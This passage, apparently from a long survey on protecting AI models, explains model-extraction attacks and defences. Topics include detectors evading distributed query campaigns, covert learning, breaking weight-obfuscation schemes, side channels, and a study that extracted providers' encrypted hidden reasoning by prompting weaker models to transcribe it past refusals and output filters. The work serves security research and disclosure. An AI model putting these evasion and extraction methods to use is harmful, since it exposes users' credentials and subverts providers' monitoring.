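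Older detectors did much worse on these queries. PRADA, from 2019, was designed for image classifiers and looks at how the distances between a user's queries are distributed. In its original tests, it detected every attack with no false alarms. On the text queries, however, it flagged 49.0% of attackers and 51.6% of honest users, which is no better than chance. SEAT, from 2021, which looks for accounts that send many similar images, flagged 15.0% of attackers and 14.3% of honest users.

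### Campaigns spread over many accounts

Film reviews are much more uniform than the traffic of a general chatbot. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) retested the simple detector's method on weekly traffic from WildChat with copying campaigns inserted. Each campaign spread about 1,640 queries a week across 50 accounts, so no account was unusually busy. The method gave false alarms 11.6% of the time, though its alarm levels were meant to give them 1% of the time. It caught 60% of campaigns that sent mathematics problems, 32% of those that sent programming problems and 1% of those that sent a broad mixture. Detectors that judged each account separately caught at most 1%.

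The difference from 0.3% probably comes from the ordinary traffic. Liu and colleagues drew their ordinary batches from the same dataset as the reference, whereas real users' interests change from week to week. Real users also form unintentional groups, since hundreds of students may send the same homework problem and a company's scripts may send similar prompts from several accounts. A detector can pick out a campaign only if the campaign is more distinctive than any of these groups.

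Khilar built a detector that looks for groups of accounts whose queries differ from normal traffic in the same way. It caught 86% to 100% of simple campaigns on 17 weeks of data held out for a final test, with about 2% false alarms. Attackers can shrink each account's deviation by adding ordinary prompts to every account, but the deviations still point in the same direction. A version of the detector that ignores their size caught these padded campaigns in 50% to 96% of weeks.

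Avoiding detection made a campaign's answers less useful for training. Khilar trained a small student model on each campaign's answers and measured how much it improved at mathematics. Campaigns that escaped all his detectors produced at most 42% of the improvement that an undisguised campaign did.

These results come from unusually favourable conditions, because the campaign's accounts made up 14% to 50% of the accounts being watched. When they made up 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that both caught campaigns and kept false alarms low. Detectors could also mistake honest customers for copiers. When a group ran a standard mathematics test from three or ten accounts, one detector flagged it in about 80% of weeks, as often as it flagged a real campaign.

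A provider can also look at when queries arrive. Suppose a campaign has eight programs sharing 40 accounts in rotation. Each program waits for its answer before moving to the next account on the list, so no more than eight accounts are busy at once, and they tend to be neighbours on the list. Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, used patterns like this to extend a list of known accounts. Starting from 20% of a group's accounts, the method ranked the rest against unrelated accounts after 20 minutes of traffic. For several common ways of sharing accounts, a member of the group ranked above an outsider at least 92% of the time.

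An attacker can escape detection by giving each program its own account. He can still do all his work this way if the accounts have generous usage limits, but if the limits are tight and he can run few programs at once, he gets only 55% to 61% of it done. The method also can't tell an attacker from a legitimate company that spreads its work over several accounts.

### What watching queries cannot guarantee

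These experiments show which campaigns particular detectors miss. In *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (2023), Ari Karchmer proved that for some models, no defence that examines the distribution of a client's queries can guarantee both completeness and soundness. Completeness means that honest clients can use the model freely, and soundness means that the defence catches anyone reverse-engineering the model before they succeed.

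The proof builds on *Covert Learning* (Canetti and Karchmer, 2021), which shows how to make useful queries that look random. For example, the output of the noisy parity model from the last section depends on whether the secret positions contain an odd number of ones. Queries such as 1000 and 0100 reveal those positions, but anyone watching would recognise them at once.

Canetti and Karchmer disguise them. Suppose again that the secret positions are the first and third, and leave out the model's errors. The learner first sends three random strings and receives these answers:

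- 0110 gives 1.
- 1011 gives 0.
- 1100 gives 1.

He secretly picks the first and last of these and adds them bit by bit, where equal bits give 0 and different bits give 1. The result, 1010, is his mask. He wants to ask about 1000, so he adds the mask to it and sends 0010. The model answers 1. To remove the mask's effect, he adds the model's answers for the two strings he picked to this one. Both were 1, so they cancel out and the answer for 1000 is 1, which tells him that the first position is secret. The observer has seen only four strings, none of which looks unusual.

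In the scheme described so far, an observer could work out which strings made up the mask by solving linear equations. To prevent this, the learner also flips a few random bits of each mask. The observer would then have to solve the noisy parity problem to recognise a masked query, this time with the learner's choice of strings as the secret. The flipped bits sometimes make an answer wrong, so the learner has to combine many answers to get a reliable result.

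Canetti and Karchmer extended the method to decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions about the input. The learner copies the model's behaviour without recovering the tree itself. He ends up with a different kind of formula that predicts almost as well as the best decision tree of reasonable size.

Karchmer proved that no efficient defence of this kind can be both complete in a basic sense and sound for every model that a decision tree of reasonable size can compute. The proof assumes that the time needed to solve noisy parity grows almost exponentially with the number of bits, and it would fail if someone found a fast solution. The attack doesn't depend on how the detector works, and the learner can choose all his queries in advance.

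A detector can still catch attackers who don't disguise their queries, and that may be most attackers. Providers can also use evidence from outside the queries, such as payment details, or defences that change the answers, since the theorem covers neither. The theorem also leaves the case of language models open. The masked queries look like random bits, which is a good disguise only if honest clients also send random-looking inputs. A prompt made of random tokens would stand out among real users' questions.

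Someone copying a language model can send honest-looking queries more easily by reselling access to it, passing on his customers' requests and keeping the answers. Khilar shows that a detector could do little if such a campaign looked exactly like some group of honest users. Suppose such a group appears in 20% of weeks. The detector would flag the group as often as it flags the campaign, so if it may raise false alarms in only 1% of weeks, it can catch the campaign at most 5% of the time.

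## Models that run on the user's own device

Rounding, added noise and query monitoring all depend on the owner's server handling every request. Some companies instead install a model on the customer's phone, car or office computer, where it answers faster and the customer's data stays on the device. The customer can unpack the software, read the machine's memory and record the data that passes between its main processor and its graphics chip (GPU). The customer can also copy the weights if the owner has done nothing to protect them. Even if the owner has protected them, the customer can see intermediate results that no API returns, time each step, and measure the chip's electromagnetic emissions.

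The main protection is a trusted execution environment, such as Intel's SGX or Arm's TrustZone, which is an area of the processor that other software, including the operating system, cannot read. These areas have little memory and no GPU, and *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) calls it impractical to run an entire state-of-the-art language model inside one. In *Game of Arrows* (2025), Wang, Dong and colleagues ran the 1.5-billion-parameter model GPT2-XL entirely inside SGX. It took 23.3 seconds per input, compared with 4.3 seconds when a GPU did the heavy arithmetic.

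Many designs therefore split the model. The GPU does the large multiplications, and the protected area does the lighter steps between them, which make up less than 8% of the arithmetic. But the large multiplications use the weights, so the owner has to scramble the weights before the GPU gets them.

### Scrambling the weights without changing the answer

A layer's weights form a table, and each column produces one output. Suppose the table has two columns, A = (4, 1) and B = (1, 3). For the input (2, 1), column A gives 2 × 4 + 1 × 1 = 9 and column B gives 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5.

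Before the GPU receives the table, the owner doubles A, triples B and swaps them. The GPU then holds (3, 9) and (8, 2), and for the same input it returns 15 and 18. The protected area swaps these back and divides them by 2 and 3 to recover 9 and 5. The column order and the multipliers are the secret key, and they never leave the protected area.

The input needs hiding too, because someone who saw enough inputs and true outputs could solve for the weights. *From Models to Services* (2026) describes a design called Slalom, in which the protected area adds random numbers R to the input X. The GPU multiplies X + R by the weights W, and the protected area then subtracts R × W, which it has calculated in advance.

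Adding a random number to every weight would hide the weights far better than swapping and rescaling columns. But the protected area would then have to multiply the input by those random numbers to remove their effect, which is as much work as running the layer. For a table with 768 rows and 768 columns, that is about 590,000 multiplications per token, whereas undoing the rescaling takes 768 divisions. Designers have therefore preferred simple changes that take little computation to reverse.

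### Matching the columns to a public model

Swapping and rescaling do not change a column's direction, meaning the ratios between its entries. Most companies that put a model on a device start from a public model and train it further on their own data, and this training barely changes the directions either. Wang and colleagues measured the distance between the directions of private and public columns, on a scale where unrelated columns are about 1 apart. A private column was 0.0006 from the public column it came from and 0.80 from the next closest.

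Their attack, ArrowMatch, compares each scrambled column with every column of the public model. Suppose the public versions of A and B are (4, 1.1) and (1, 2.9). The scrambled column (8, 2) points in almost the same direction as the public version of A, so it must be A. The attacker then shrinks it to the length of the public column, which gives about (4.02, 1.01). This is closer to the private weights than the public column was, because scrambling didn't change the direction that private training gave the column. The attacker then briefly trains the reassembled model on answers from the original, using less than 1% as many examples as the owner used.

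Wang and colleagues tested ArrowMatch on five published scrambling schemes, and it put over 99% of columns back in the right place. The table gives the accuracy of some of the copies, in percent. For the "answers only" column, the attacker ignored the scrambled weights and trained the public model on the same few answers.

| Model and task | Answers only | Five older schemes | ArrowCloak | Weights unprotected |
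|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base, 100 kinds of object | 44.1 | 86.8–89.9 | 55.2 | 92.8 |
| BERT-Base, logical inference | 56.5 | 82.7–83.6 | 57.0 | 83.9 |
| GPT2-Base, film reviews | 48.9 | 89.5–90.1 | 52.9 | 91.3 |
| GPT2-XL, film reviews | 67.0 | 94.7–95.2 | 60.2 | 95.0 |

Averaged over all the tests, the copies were 1.67 times as accurate as copies made from answers alone. With unprotected weights, the figure would have been only 1.70. Earlier researchers had tested such schemes by training on the scrambled weights without unscrambling them. The schemes had looked safe because this method gives worse results than ignoring the weights.

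One of the five schemes, TSQP, trains the private model to differ from the public one. It did slightly better than most of the others, but the owner can't make the two models very different without reducing the private one's accuracy.

### ArrowCloak

ArrowCloak is the replacement that Wang and colleagues proposed. It adds a different multiple of one secret list of numbers, the mask, to every column before shuffling them. If w is a private column and v is the mask, the GPU holds

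p·w + q·v,

where p and q are secret numbers that differ from column to column. This changes the column's direction. To recover the true output, the protected area multiplies the input by v once, subtracts q times the result and divides by p.

As the table shows, ArrowMatch did little better against ArrowCloak than an attacker who ignored the weights. The slowdown was moderate. On a desktop computer with SGX, GPT2-XL with ArrowCloak took 6.4 seconds per input. Across the models tested, ArrowCloak was 46% slower on average than a split model with unscrambled weights, but 2.8 times as fast as running everything in the protected area.

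Wang and colleagues also argued that undoing ArrowCloak is as hard as learning with errors, a problem that much modern cryptography relies on. It resembles the noisy parity problem described earlier, but with large numbers instead of bits. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) found in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* that the argument runs in the wrong direction. A designer has to prove that anyone who can break the scheme could also solve the known problem, but Wang and colleagues only rewrote their scheme to look like the problem. The hard version also requires independent random numbers, whereas ArrowCloak's all derive from the same private weights.

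A scheme can be secure even if its proof is faulty, but Liu and colleagues then broke ArrowCloak too, about a year after its publication. Their attack relies on every column having the same mask. Suppose A and B each have a third entry, and the mask changes only that entry, so that the GPU holds (3, 9, −80) and (8, 2, 57). Neither column now points in its original direction, but the third entries are much larger than the rest. An attacker can therefore guess where the mask is, ignore the third entry and match the columns by the first two, as before.

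In a real model the mask is spread over all the entries. The attacker finds it by taking the direction in which the scrambled columns vary most. This is done by computing singular values, as in the attack on the final layer of OpenAI's models. In the three models where Liu and colleagues checked this estimate, it was off by at most 0.032 degrees. They then removed that direction from both the public and the scrambled columns, matched the two sets of columns, and used each match to work out p and q.

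The attack recovered between 99.92% and 100% of the column positions in six models, including two image generators. The three copied classifiers gave the same answer as the originals on 94.4% to 99.5% of test inputs. The attack needed no queries or training data and took about 11.5 seconds on BERT-Base.

One possible fix is to use more masks, so that removing them also removes more of the information about each column. Liu and colleagues tried this on a BERT-Base model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative.

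| Number of masks | Extra work in the protected area, compared with running all the multiplications there | Answers on which copy and original agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 99.5% |
| 64 | 12.5% | 95.5% |
| 128 | 25% | 90.0% |
| 256 | 50% | 74.4% |
| 512 | 100% | 48.1% |

With two possible labels, 48.1% agreement is no better than guessing, so 512 masks do protect the model. But with that many masks, the protected area does as much arithmetic as it would if it ran all the multiplications itself, so the owner gains nothing from using the GPU.

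### Changing the key helps the attacker

Owners often change the secret key every few rounds so that an attacker can't accumulate observations under one key. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to exploit these changes. Each new key gives the attacker another scrambled version of the same weights. The masks in different versions usually point in different directions, so the part of a column that one mask covers is visible in another version.

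Zhou and colleagues first showed that seven published schemes, including ArrowCloak and TSQP, use only four operations on the weights. They reorder columns, rescale them, change a small fraction of the entries, or add a few shared masks. Any sequence of these operations reduces to a single formula,

(W + S + L) · D · Π,

where S holds the few changed entries, L the shared masks, D the multipliers and Π the new order. An owner who stacks several schemes on top of each other therefore gets another scheme of the same form, and one attack can target them all.

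The attack, Collapse, lines up the columns of several versions, uses four of them to remove the masks, and compares the result with the public model. Against five published schemes and the full formula, Collapse produced copies with an average accuracy of about 90%, compared with 91.1% for an attacker who had the weights and 62.5% for one who had only a few answers. One of the five schemes was LoRO, which adds a small number of shared masks. Xiong and colleagues (2025) reported in *LoRO* that it slowed a model by a factor of only 1.49, compared with 112 for running everything in the protected area.

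The defence that Zhou and colleagues propose makes each scrambled column a combination of several private ones, and does the same to the rows. Its overhead is about the same as ArrowCloak's, and it reduced the average accuracy of the copies to 62.2%, roughly what an attacker gets from answers alone. But it failed in some cases. On film reviews, the copy of a Qwen model with half a billion parameters reached 66.9%, compared with 51.2% from answers alone. Zhou and colleagues tested the defence only against the original form of Collapse. ArrowCloak had passed a similar test against ArrowMatch, and the training defence for small networks had passed one before Wu and colleagues adapted the attack.

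All three attacks depend on a public model, and they mostly recover the changes that private training made to it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the older schemes may still protect a model trained from scratch. But Collapse uses the public model only in its last stage, so it might still strip the masks from such a model and leave only the order and scale of the columns hidden. The largest model in any of these experiments had about 1.5 billion parameters.

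### Keeping everything in protected hardware

Wang, Guan and colleagues write in *SLIM* that existing scrambling schemes are either slow or insecure. An owner could avoid this choice if the GPU had a protected mode. Nvidia's Hopper chips have one, and *From Models to Services* reports that it slows most language model queries by less than 7%. The slowdown comes mainly from encrypting data as it moves between the processor and the GPU, and it approaches zero for larger models and longer texts.

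This can protect a model on a customer's own server, but Hopper is a data-centre chip, and phones and ordinary computers rarely have anything similar. *TZ-LLM*, by Wang, Shi and colleagues, proposes a system that uses TrustZone to protect a model on a phone. One difficulty it addresses is that keeping the weights in protected memory makes the model respond quickly but uses memory the phone needs for other things.

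### Reading a network from a chip's emissions

A trusted execution environment stops other software from reading the weights, but an attacker with the right equipment can still measure the chip from outside. The chip's power use, electromagnetic emissions and computation time all depend slightly on the numbers it is processing. Security researchers call these side channels and have used them since the 1990s to extract secret keys from devices such as smartcards. Liu et al. and Zhou et al. both exclude side channels from their analyses.

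*BarraCUDA* (2023) describes an attack of this kind on Nvidia's Jetson boards, small computers with a GPU that are used in devices such as robots and cameras. According to the survey *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), the attacker must have physical access to the board, know the network's architecture, and be able to choose its inputs. The researchers placed an electromagnetic probe close to the GPU of a Jetson Nano and recorded about 15 million measurements over ten days, from which they recovered the weights and biases of convolutional layers.

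They did it by guessing each weight's value. Suppose that a chip emits a stronger signal when it handles a number with more ones in binary, and that the attacker sends the inputs 1, 3 and 5. If the weight is 3, the products are 3, 9 and 15, which are 11, 1001 and 1111 in binary, so the signals should have strengths 2, 2 and 4. If the weight is 5, the products are 5, 15 and 25, and the strengths should be 2, 4 and 3. The attacker compares each prediction with his recordings and keeps the guess that fits best. Other activity on the chip drowns out the signal in any single recording, so he needs millions of them.

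Unlike attacks that recover weights from numerical outputs, this one does not need precise scores from the network. It would probably be much harder on a language model. A convolutional layer reuses its small kernels across the whole image, so an attacker has few weights to find and many chances to measure each one. A language model layer can have millions of weights and uses each one once per token.

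Emissions can also reveal the architecture, which the attack on the Jetson Nano takes as known. *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU* (2024) combines electromagnetic and timing measurements to tell different network designs apart. TPUXtract (2025), by Kurian, Aysu and two colleagues, targets Google's Edge TPU, a small chip for running neural networks on devices. It recovers hyperparameters (design choices such as the type and size of each layer) but not the weights.

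The standard countermeasure is to split each number into random parts and compute on the parts separately, so that the emissions from computing on any one part reveal nothing about the original number. This takes extra computation and is easiest to include when designing a chip. *No TPU Left Behind* (2025) looks at how to add side-channel protection to Edge TPUs after the design stage.

### Response times of hosted models

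An attacker without access to the machine can also learn about users' conversations by measuring response times over a network. Many services speed up a language model by having a smaller model guess several tokens ahead, which the large model then checks together, so predictable text arrives faster. Carlini and Nasr (2024), in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, showed that someone who can watch a user's encrypted traffic can learn about its content from these changes in speed. On open-source systems, they identified the topic of a conversation, such as medical advice or coding, with a precision above 90%. On ChatGPT and Claude, they could distinguish between specific messages or infer the user's language. An attacker who also sent queries could recover phone and credit card numbers from messages on open-source systems. The usual remedy is to make timing independent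 of the computation, for example by sending tokens at a fixed rate. That rate has to be slow enough for the least predictable text, so users lose much of the speed gained from guessing ahead.

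## Encrypted reasoning at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

Many customers who use a reasoning model through an API have a complete encrypted copy of its hidden reasoning on their own computers. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz et al., 2026) describes a way to read these copies without breaking the encryption. The researchers sent a strong model's encrypted reasoning to a weaker model from the same company. The weaker model could read the reasoning and was easier to prompt into writing it out. This worked on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in July 2026 and stopped working after the researchers told the companies.

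### Why customers hold a copy

According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), a guide for customers who use Claude through Amazon's cloud, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned all of its reasoning, and Anthropic switched to summaries and encrypted copies with the Claude 4 models.

Customers send the encrypted copy back so that the model can use its earlier reasoning. Suppose a customer asks for a flight to Rome under £200. The model works out which dates and airports to try, sends a search request to the customer's software, and stops. Without its earlier reasoning, it would have to work everything out again when the results came back. AWS's *Thinking encryption* says that customers strictly need to return the reasoning only when the model uses tools like this search, but OpenAI says that models generally perform better and cost less to run when they get it back.

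A provider could store the reasoning on its own servers, but these APIs are often stateless: the server keeps nothing after it replies, and the customer's software resends the whole conversation with each new request. This saves the provider storage, and some customers insist on it. According to OpenAI's data guide, the company never stores responses for organisations under its "zero data retention" setting, even if the customer requests it. A stateless server can continue only from what the customer sends, so the provider has to give the customer the encrypted reasoning to send back with the next request.

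### How authenticated encryption works

Encryption turns text into apparently random characters that only someone with the key can decode. Encryption alone doesn't prevent people from altering those characters, and a customer who could alter a model's reasoning might be able to steer what the model does next. Authenticated encryption also adds a tag, a short code that the server calculates from the encrypted text and a secret key. When a customer sends the encrypted reasoning back, the server calculates the tag again. If anyone has changed even one character, the tags don't match and the server rejects the reasoning. The tag can also cover a readable label, called associated data, such as the name of the model that produced the reasoning.

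As of July 2026, no provider had published a detailed description of its scheme, so outsiders had to infer how it worked from the encrypted blocks. In *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (Green, 2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green reports that the blocks grew when the models thought harder and that any change to the encrypted data produced an error. Both facts suggest authenticated encryption. Anthropic calls the field a "signature", but Green found no sign of a digital signature in it. He guessed that OpenAI's blocks follow a public standard called Fernet. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Willison, 2026), a short post about the paper of the same name, includes a sample block that starts with "gAAAAA", as Fernet tokens do.

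Encryption doesn't hide how long a text is. Green put a secret byte in an application's instructions and inferred its bits from how much the model reasoned about each one, which affected both the size of the encrypted block and the response time. The visible answers revealed nothing about the byte. Better encryption would not close this side channel, which is like the ones described in the last section.

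### Genuine blocks in the wrong conversation

A valid tag proves that the provider made the block, but not that the block belongs to the person who sends it or to the conversation in which it arrives. If the provider checks only the tag, and any of its models can decrypt the block, then anyone who obtains another user's block can send it in a new conversation to the model most likely to reveal its contents.

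Green found in May 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both accepted old encrypted reasoning blocks in new conversations, even under a different account. He concluded that each company was probably using one key for all its customers. This matters for the promise of zero data retention, because anyone who obtained a company's key could read the reasoning of all its customers.

Green also tested whether the model used these blocks or the server merely accepted them. In one session, he had GPT-5.5 reason about a social security number. He then sent the encrypted block to a new session under another account, and the model gave the same number, although he had not mentioned it there. But when he told the model in the first session to keep the data from the user, the model in the second session mostly withheld it. He thought there was probably some way to extract the text, and published his results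 so that someone else could look for it.

He had reported the problem to both companies. OpenAI replied that it could not reproduce his findings. Anthropic saw no security implications, but said it might warn developers in its documentation.

### Reading one model's reasoning through another

Panfilov and colleagues found that a provider's models often accepted each other's blocks of encrypted reasoning. Companies train their strongest models to refuse requests for their hidden reasoning, and may also check requests and answers with separate filters, but their small, cheap models have weaker defences. An attacker could therefore obtain a block from a strong model with an ordinary request and have a small model transcribe it. Because the attacker would not have to ask the strong model for its reasoning, a provider watching that model for suspicious requests might see none.

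The providers had a reason to let blocks move between models. A customer may start a task on an expensive model and finish it on a cheap one, or the provider may switch models automatically. In either case, the second model does better if it can read the first one's reasoning. The table shows which combinations worked.

| Provider | Models tested | Who could read whose blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5, Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 | Every model could read every other model's blocks, except that only Fable 5 could read Fable 5's |
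| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, o4-mini | The GPT-5.6 models could read all blocks, but the older models could not read GPT-5.6's |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3 Pro, Robotics 1.6, 3.5 Flash, 3 Flash, 3.1 Flash Lite | Every model could read every block |

Because of the exception for Fable 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models, no weaker Claude model could reveal Fable 5's reasoning. Panfilov and colleagues don't say why it was different. The exception shows that Anthropic could stop other models from reading one model's blocks while still letting that model read theirs.

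The attack was easiest on Claude, where a single fixed request to Haiku 4.5 worked for all the models in the main test. OpenAI's models took many more attempts. OpenAI's API sometimes rejected a reply that repeated more than about 50 tokens in a row of the original reasoning, so the company was apparently already comparing answers with hidden traces. These rejections slowed the researchers but did not stop them.

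Decoding 10,000 traces with Haiku 4.5 would cost an estimated $720, or about seven cents each, assuming 12,000 tokens of input and 12,000 of output per trace. An attacker would also have to pay for the stronger model to produce the traces, unless they were collected from sessions other people had published.

Panfilov and colleagues recovered hidden reasoning but did not report training a student model on the decoded text. How good a copy someone could have made from it must therefore be inferred from other work, such as experiments with synthetic reconstructions of reasoning.

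### How accurate the transcriptions were

Only the providers have the original traces, so the researchers could not check their transcriptions word for word. They checked the length instead, since a complete transcription should have as many tokens as the API bills for. A summary would be too short, and there is no obvious reason why invented text would be the right length.

Panfilov and colleagues gave each model 120 programming problems from Codeforces, a competition website, and decoded the resulting blocks of encrypted reasoning. They report in a blog post that the median ratio of recovered to billed tokens was 1.00 for all three providers, and that 82% to 89% of the transcriptions came within 5% of the original length. The runs were limited to 12,000 tokens, so they don't show how well the method works on the longest traces.

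A matching length is good evidence that little is missing, but it doesn't show that the words are right. A transcription that changed "7 × 8 = 56" to "7 × 8 = 54" would have the same length as the original. The length test is also weaker for OpenAI's models, because the researchers produced as many as 50 transcriptions of a trace and kept the one whose length was closest to the billed figure, so some of the agreement comes from selection. They also used length to choose among transcriptions of Gemini's reasoning. The transcriptions of Claude's reasoning matched without this step and varied little between attempts, so the evidence for them is the strongest.

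Some of the content also supports the accuracy of the transcriptions. The researchers decoded published runs of the ClawBench test, in which models carry out online tasks for a fictional man named Alex Green. The text they recovered from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 included his name, street address and e-mail address. A small model that was only inventing a plausible trace would be unlikely to produce these details. These matches confirm particular facts, but the wording around them remains uncertain.

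### What the summaries left out

The transcriptions were about five times as long as the summaries that the APIs returned. Outsiders rarely have both to compare. Panfilov and colleagues looked at 18 traces from Claude Opus 4.8 and 15 from GPT-5.6 Sol, all on problems from a 2025 mathematics competition. Half of the Opus traces stated the answer before working it out, presumably because the model remembered the problem. Most of the summaries showed this too. In one case, though, the trace introduced its calculation with "Let me verify by computing", and the summary changed this to "Let me set up coordinates", which makes a check look like a derivation.

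That example depends on a single phrase in a transcription that may not be word-perfect. A GPT-5.6 Sol trace gives clearer evidence. In its hidden reasoning, the model solved a probability problem by counting 1,920 favourable arrangements out of 10,395 and reducing the fraction to 128/693. The summary covered only the end of the trace, where the model was deciding how to present its answer. It contained no mathematics, so a customer could not have used it to check the model's working.

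### Secrets in published sessions

Programmers and researchers often publish records of an AI agent's work, for example so that others can reproduce a test. These records can include the encrypted blocks. Because the providers had not tied the blocks to an account, anyone who downloaded a record could have them decoded.

Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 public sessions from GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where people share code and models, and decoded 315,320 blocks. About three quarters came from OpenAI's models and the rest from Anthropic's. The researchers then used language models in two passes to find sensitive details. They found some in 0.3% of the blocks, but because a session can have hundreds of blocks, 4.9% of the sessions were affected.

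The figures most often repeated from this scan are 367 items of personal data and 182 credentials, such as passwords and the keys that give software access to paid services. Both figures include items from benchmark sessions, many of which feature made-up people like Alex Green. The table separates out the benchmark items and counts each distinct item once.

| Kind of item | All sessions | Without benchmarks | Found only in the reasoning |
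|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 367 | 204 | 13 |
| Credentials | 182 | 126 | 16 |
| File and repository paths | 281 | 279 | 24 |
| Other, mostly technical | 111 | 95 | 11 |
| Total | 941 | 704 | 64 |

File paths make up a large part of the 704 total and are usually much less sensitive than passwords. The credentials from non-benchmark sessions, which include 62 API keys and 33 passwords, are more serious. The counts are approximate because the researchers told the second language model to treat doubtful cases as real, and they deleted the secrets after counting them.

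The last column counts items that appeared nowhere in the readable part of the session. Some may have come from the model's stored memory of the user. Others were probably secrets that the user removed from the visible text before publishing it but could not remove from the encrypted part. Asking an agent to clean up a session could make matters worse, because its hidden reasoning often listed the values it was about to delete.

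Most of the other items were already visible in the published text, so decoding the reasoning did not newly expose them. But careful users could protect themselves only by deleting every reasoning block. Panfilov and colleagues recommend doing this before sharing a session, and treating any secret that passed through an already published session as exposed.

The paper also describes how attackers could use the flaw to obtain harmful material that a model had withheld from its answer, or to influence sessions that other people later resumed.

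### Remedies and what they cost

The most thorough remedy is to keep the reasoning on the provider's servers and give the customer only a random reference number. A stolen number would be useless if the server also checked whose it was. The provider would have to store a great deal of text, and its API would become more complicated. Customers who require zero data retention could not use this design, and others would lose some freedom to move their work. In the OpenAI forum thread *Unable to fetch encrypted content with stored responses*, a developer complains that he can't get an encrypted copy of reasoning that OpenAI has stored, which prevents him from moving a conversation to another project or resuming it after 30 days.

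A provider that wants to stay stateless can instead tie each block to its context. The simplest way is to put the customer's account number in the label that the tag covers. The server then compares that number with the account making the request, which needs no storage and almost no computation. This would have made the blocks in published sessions useless to strangers. However, colleagues with separate accounts could no longer continue each other's sessions, and the check would not stop an attacker from decoding reasoning generated under his own account.

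The server could also refuse blocks that came from a different model. An attacker would then have to get the strong model itself to reveal its reasoning, but a customer who switched to a cheaper model would lose the reasoning from earlier in the task. Fable 5's arrangement was a compromise. Customers could keep a conversation's earlier reasoning when they switched to Fable 5, but could not carry Fable 5's reasoning over to a weaker model.

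Tying blocks to the conversation's history is harder. Panfilov and colleagues propose using hashes, which are short fingerprints of a text that change completely if any character changes. Each new block would carry a fingerprint that depends on the account, the session and the block before it. Leaving out the random numbers that the scheme mixes in, the fingerprint in block *n* + 1 is

H(account, session, H(block *n*)),

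where H is the function that computes the fingerprint. If an attacker takes the third block out of a conversation and sends it alone, the server finds no second block that matches the fingerprint and rejects the request.

The same check would also reject some requests from honest customers. Software often deletes or condenses the early parts of long conversations because they become expensive, and users sometimes return to an earlier point and continue differently. Both change what comes before a block. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that the server could keep a small set of fingerprints for each session, enough to confirm that the remaining blocks are in the right order, but it would then no longer be fully stateless. An attacker could also send the whole conversation in its original order. This costs more than sending a single block, but the scheme does not prevent it.

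They also suggest that the server should never accept the same block twice. As stated, this rule would break ordinary use, because a stateless API receives the earlier blocks again with every request. To distinguish a normal continuation from a replay, the server would have to store some information about the session.

A new label can't protect blocks that are already public, so the provider has to retire the old key and refuse everything encrypted with it. This also stops customers from resuming their saved sessions. Panfilov and colleagues recommend a transition period in which customers can prove that a session is theirs and have its blocks reissued.

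All these measures restrict which models can read a block of encrypted reasoning, but at least one model must be able to read it. If a customer can get that model to write out what it has read, the encryption doesn't protect the reasoning. Providers can train their models, including the cheap ones, to refuse, but they can't be sure that a model will refuse every time. They could also delete the reasoning after each answer, which would leave nothing to steal, but they would lose the performance gain that OpenAI reports when models get their reasoning back.

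All the providers acknowledged the report from Panfilov and colleagues, who then could not repeat their attacks. According to the researchers' blog post, the providers mostly fixed the problem by checking blocks more strictly, for example by including a fingerprint of the session. Anthropic's *Release notes* describe a check on the preceding conversation in its later Fable and Mythos models. These changes had an effect, since the original attacks failed, but a different attack might still succeed.

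### Kimi K3 and Claude's style

Panfilov and colleagues also used the decoded traces to look for signs that other companies had already trained their models on Claude's or GPT's reasoning. They concentrated on Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They describe this part of their work as exploratory and say it cannot establish distillation.

In the main test, the researchers took 30 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. They started Kimi K3's reasoning on each question with the first 1% of Claude Opus 4.8's decoded reasoning, which was sometimes only four or five words. Kimi K3 then wrote the rest of its reasoning and its answer on its own. The researchers scored how many short word sequences the answer shared with the opening of Opus's answer. They did the same with Inkling, another open-weight model, and then had Kimi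 K3 and Inkling start from each other's reasoning. They kept the closest match from each batch of up to 100 answers and averaged the scores across batches. Each cell gives the average score without the borrowed opening and then with it.

| Model answering | Opening taken from | Science and mathematics | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Opus 4.8 | 0.160 → 0.305 | 0.203 → 0.289 |
| Inkling | Opus 4.8 | 0.205 → 0.217 | 0.239 → 0.241 |
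| Kimi K3 | Inkling | 0.337 → 0.359 | 0.263 → 0.272 |
| Inkling | Kimi K3 | 0.411 → 0.414 | 0.306 → 0.320 |

Only the two changes in the first row were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. So Kimi K3 does not simply imitate whatever opening it gets, and Opus's openings do not affect every model this way.

Other tests found weaker effects. On a separate set of 90 mathematics and programming problems, a simple classifier could tell Kimi K3's reasoning from Opus's about 99% of the time, and about 97% when Kimi K3 started from four of Opus's words. The researchers found no sign that Kimi K3 had memorised the traces. On the exam questions, they estimate that reproducing the next 16 tokens of Opus's reasoning would take around ten billion attempts.

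The change in style could come from training on Claude's output, but it could also come from ordinary web text. People have posted many of Claude's answers online, and a model trained on them might learn that certain openings go with a certain manner of writing. Two companies might also have used similar training data. The sample was small, the traces were imperfect transcriptions, and the researchers ran the open models through outside services whose settings they could not fully control. Even if Kimi K3 did learn from Claude, the test cannot show whether it learned anything from Claude's hidden reasoning, because the clearest effect was on the visible answers.

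## Rebuilding hidden reasoning from answers and summaries

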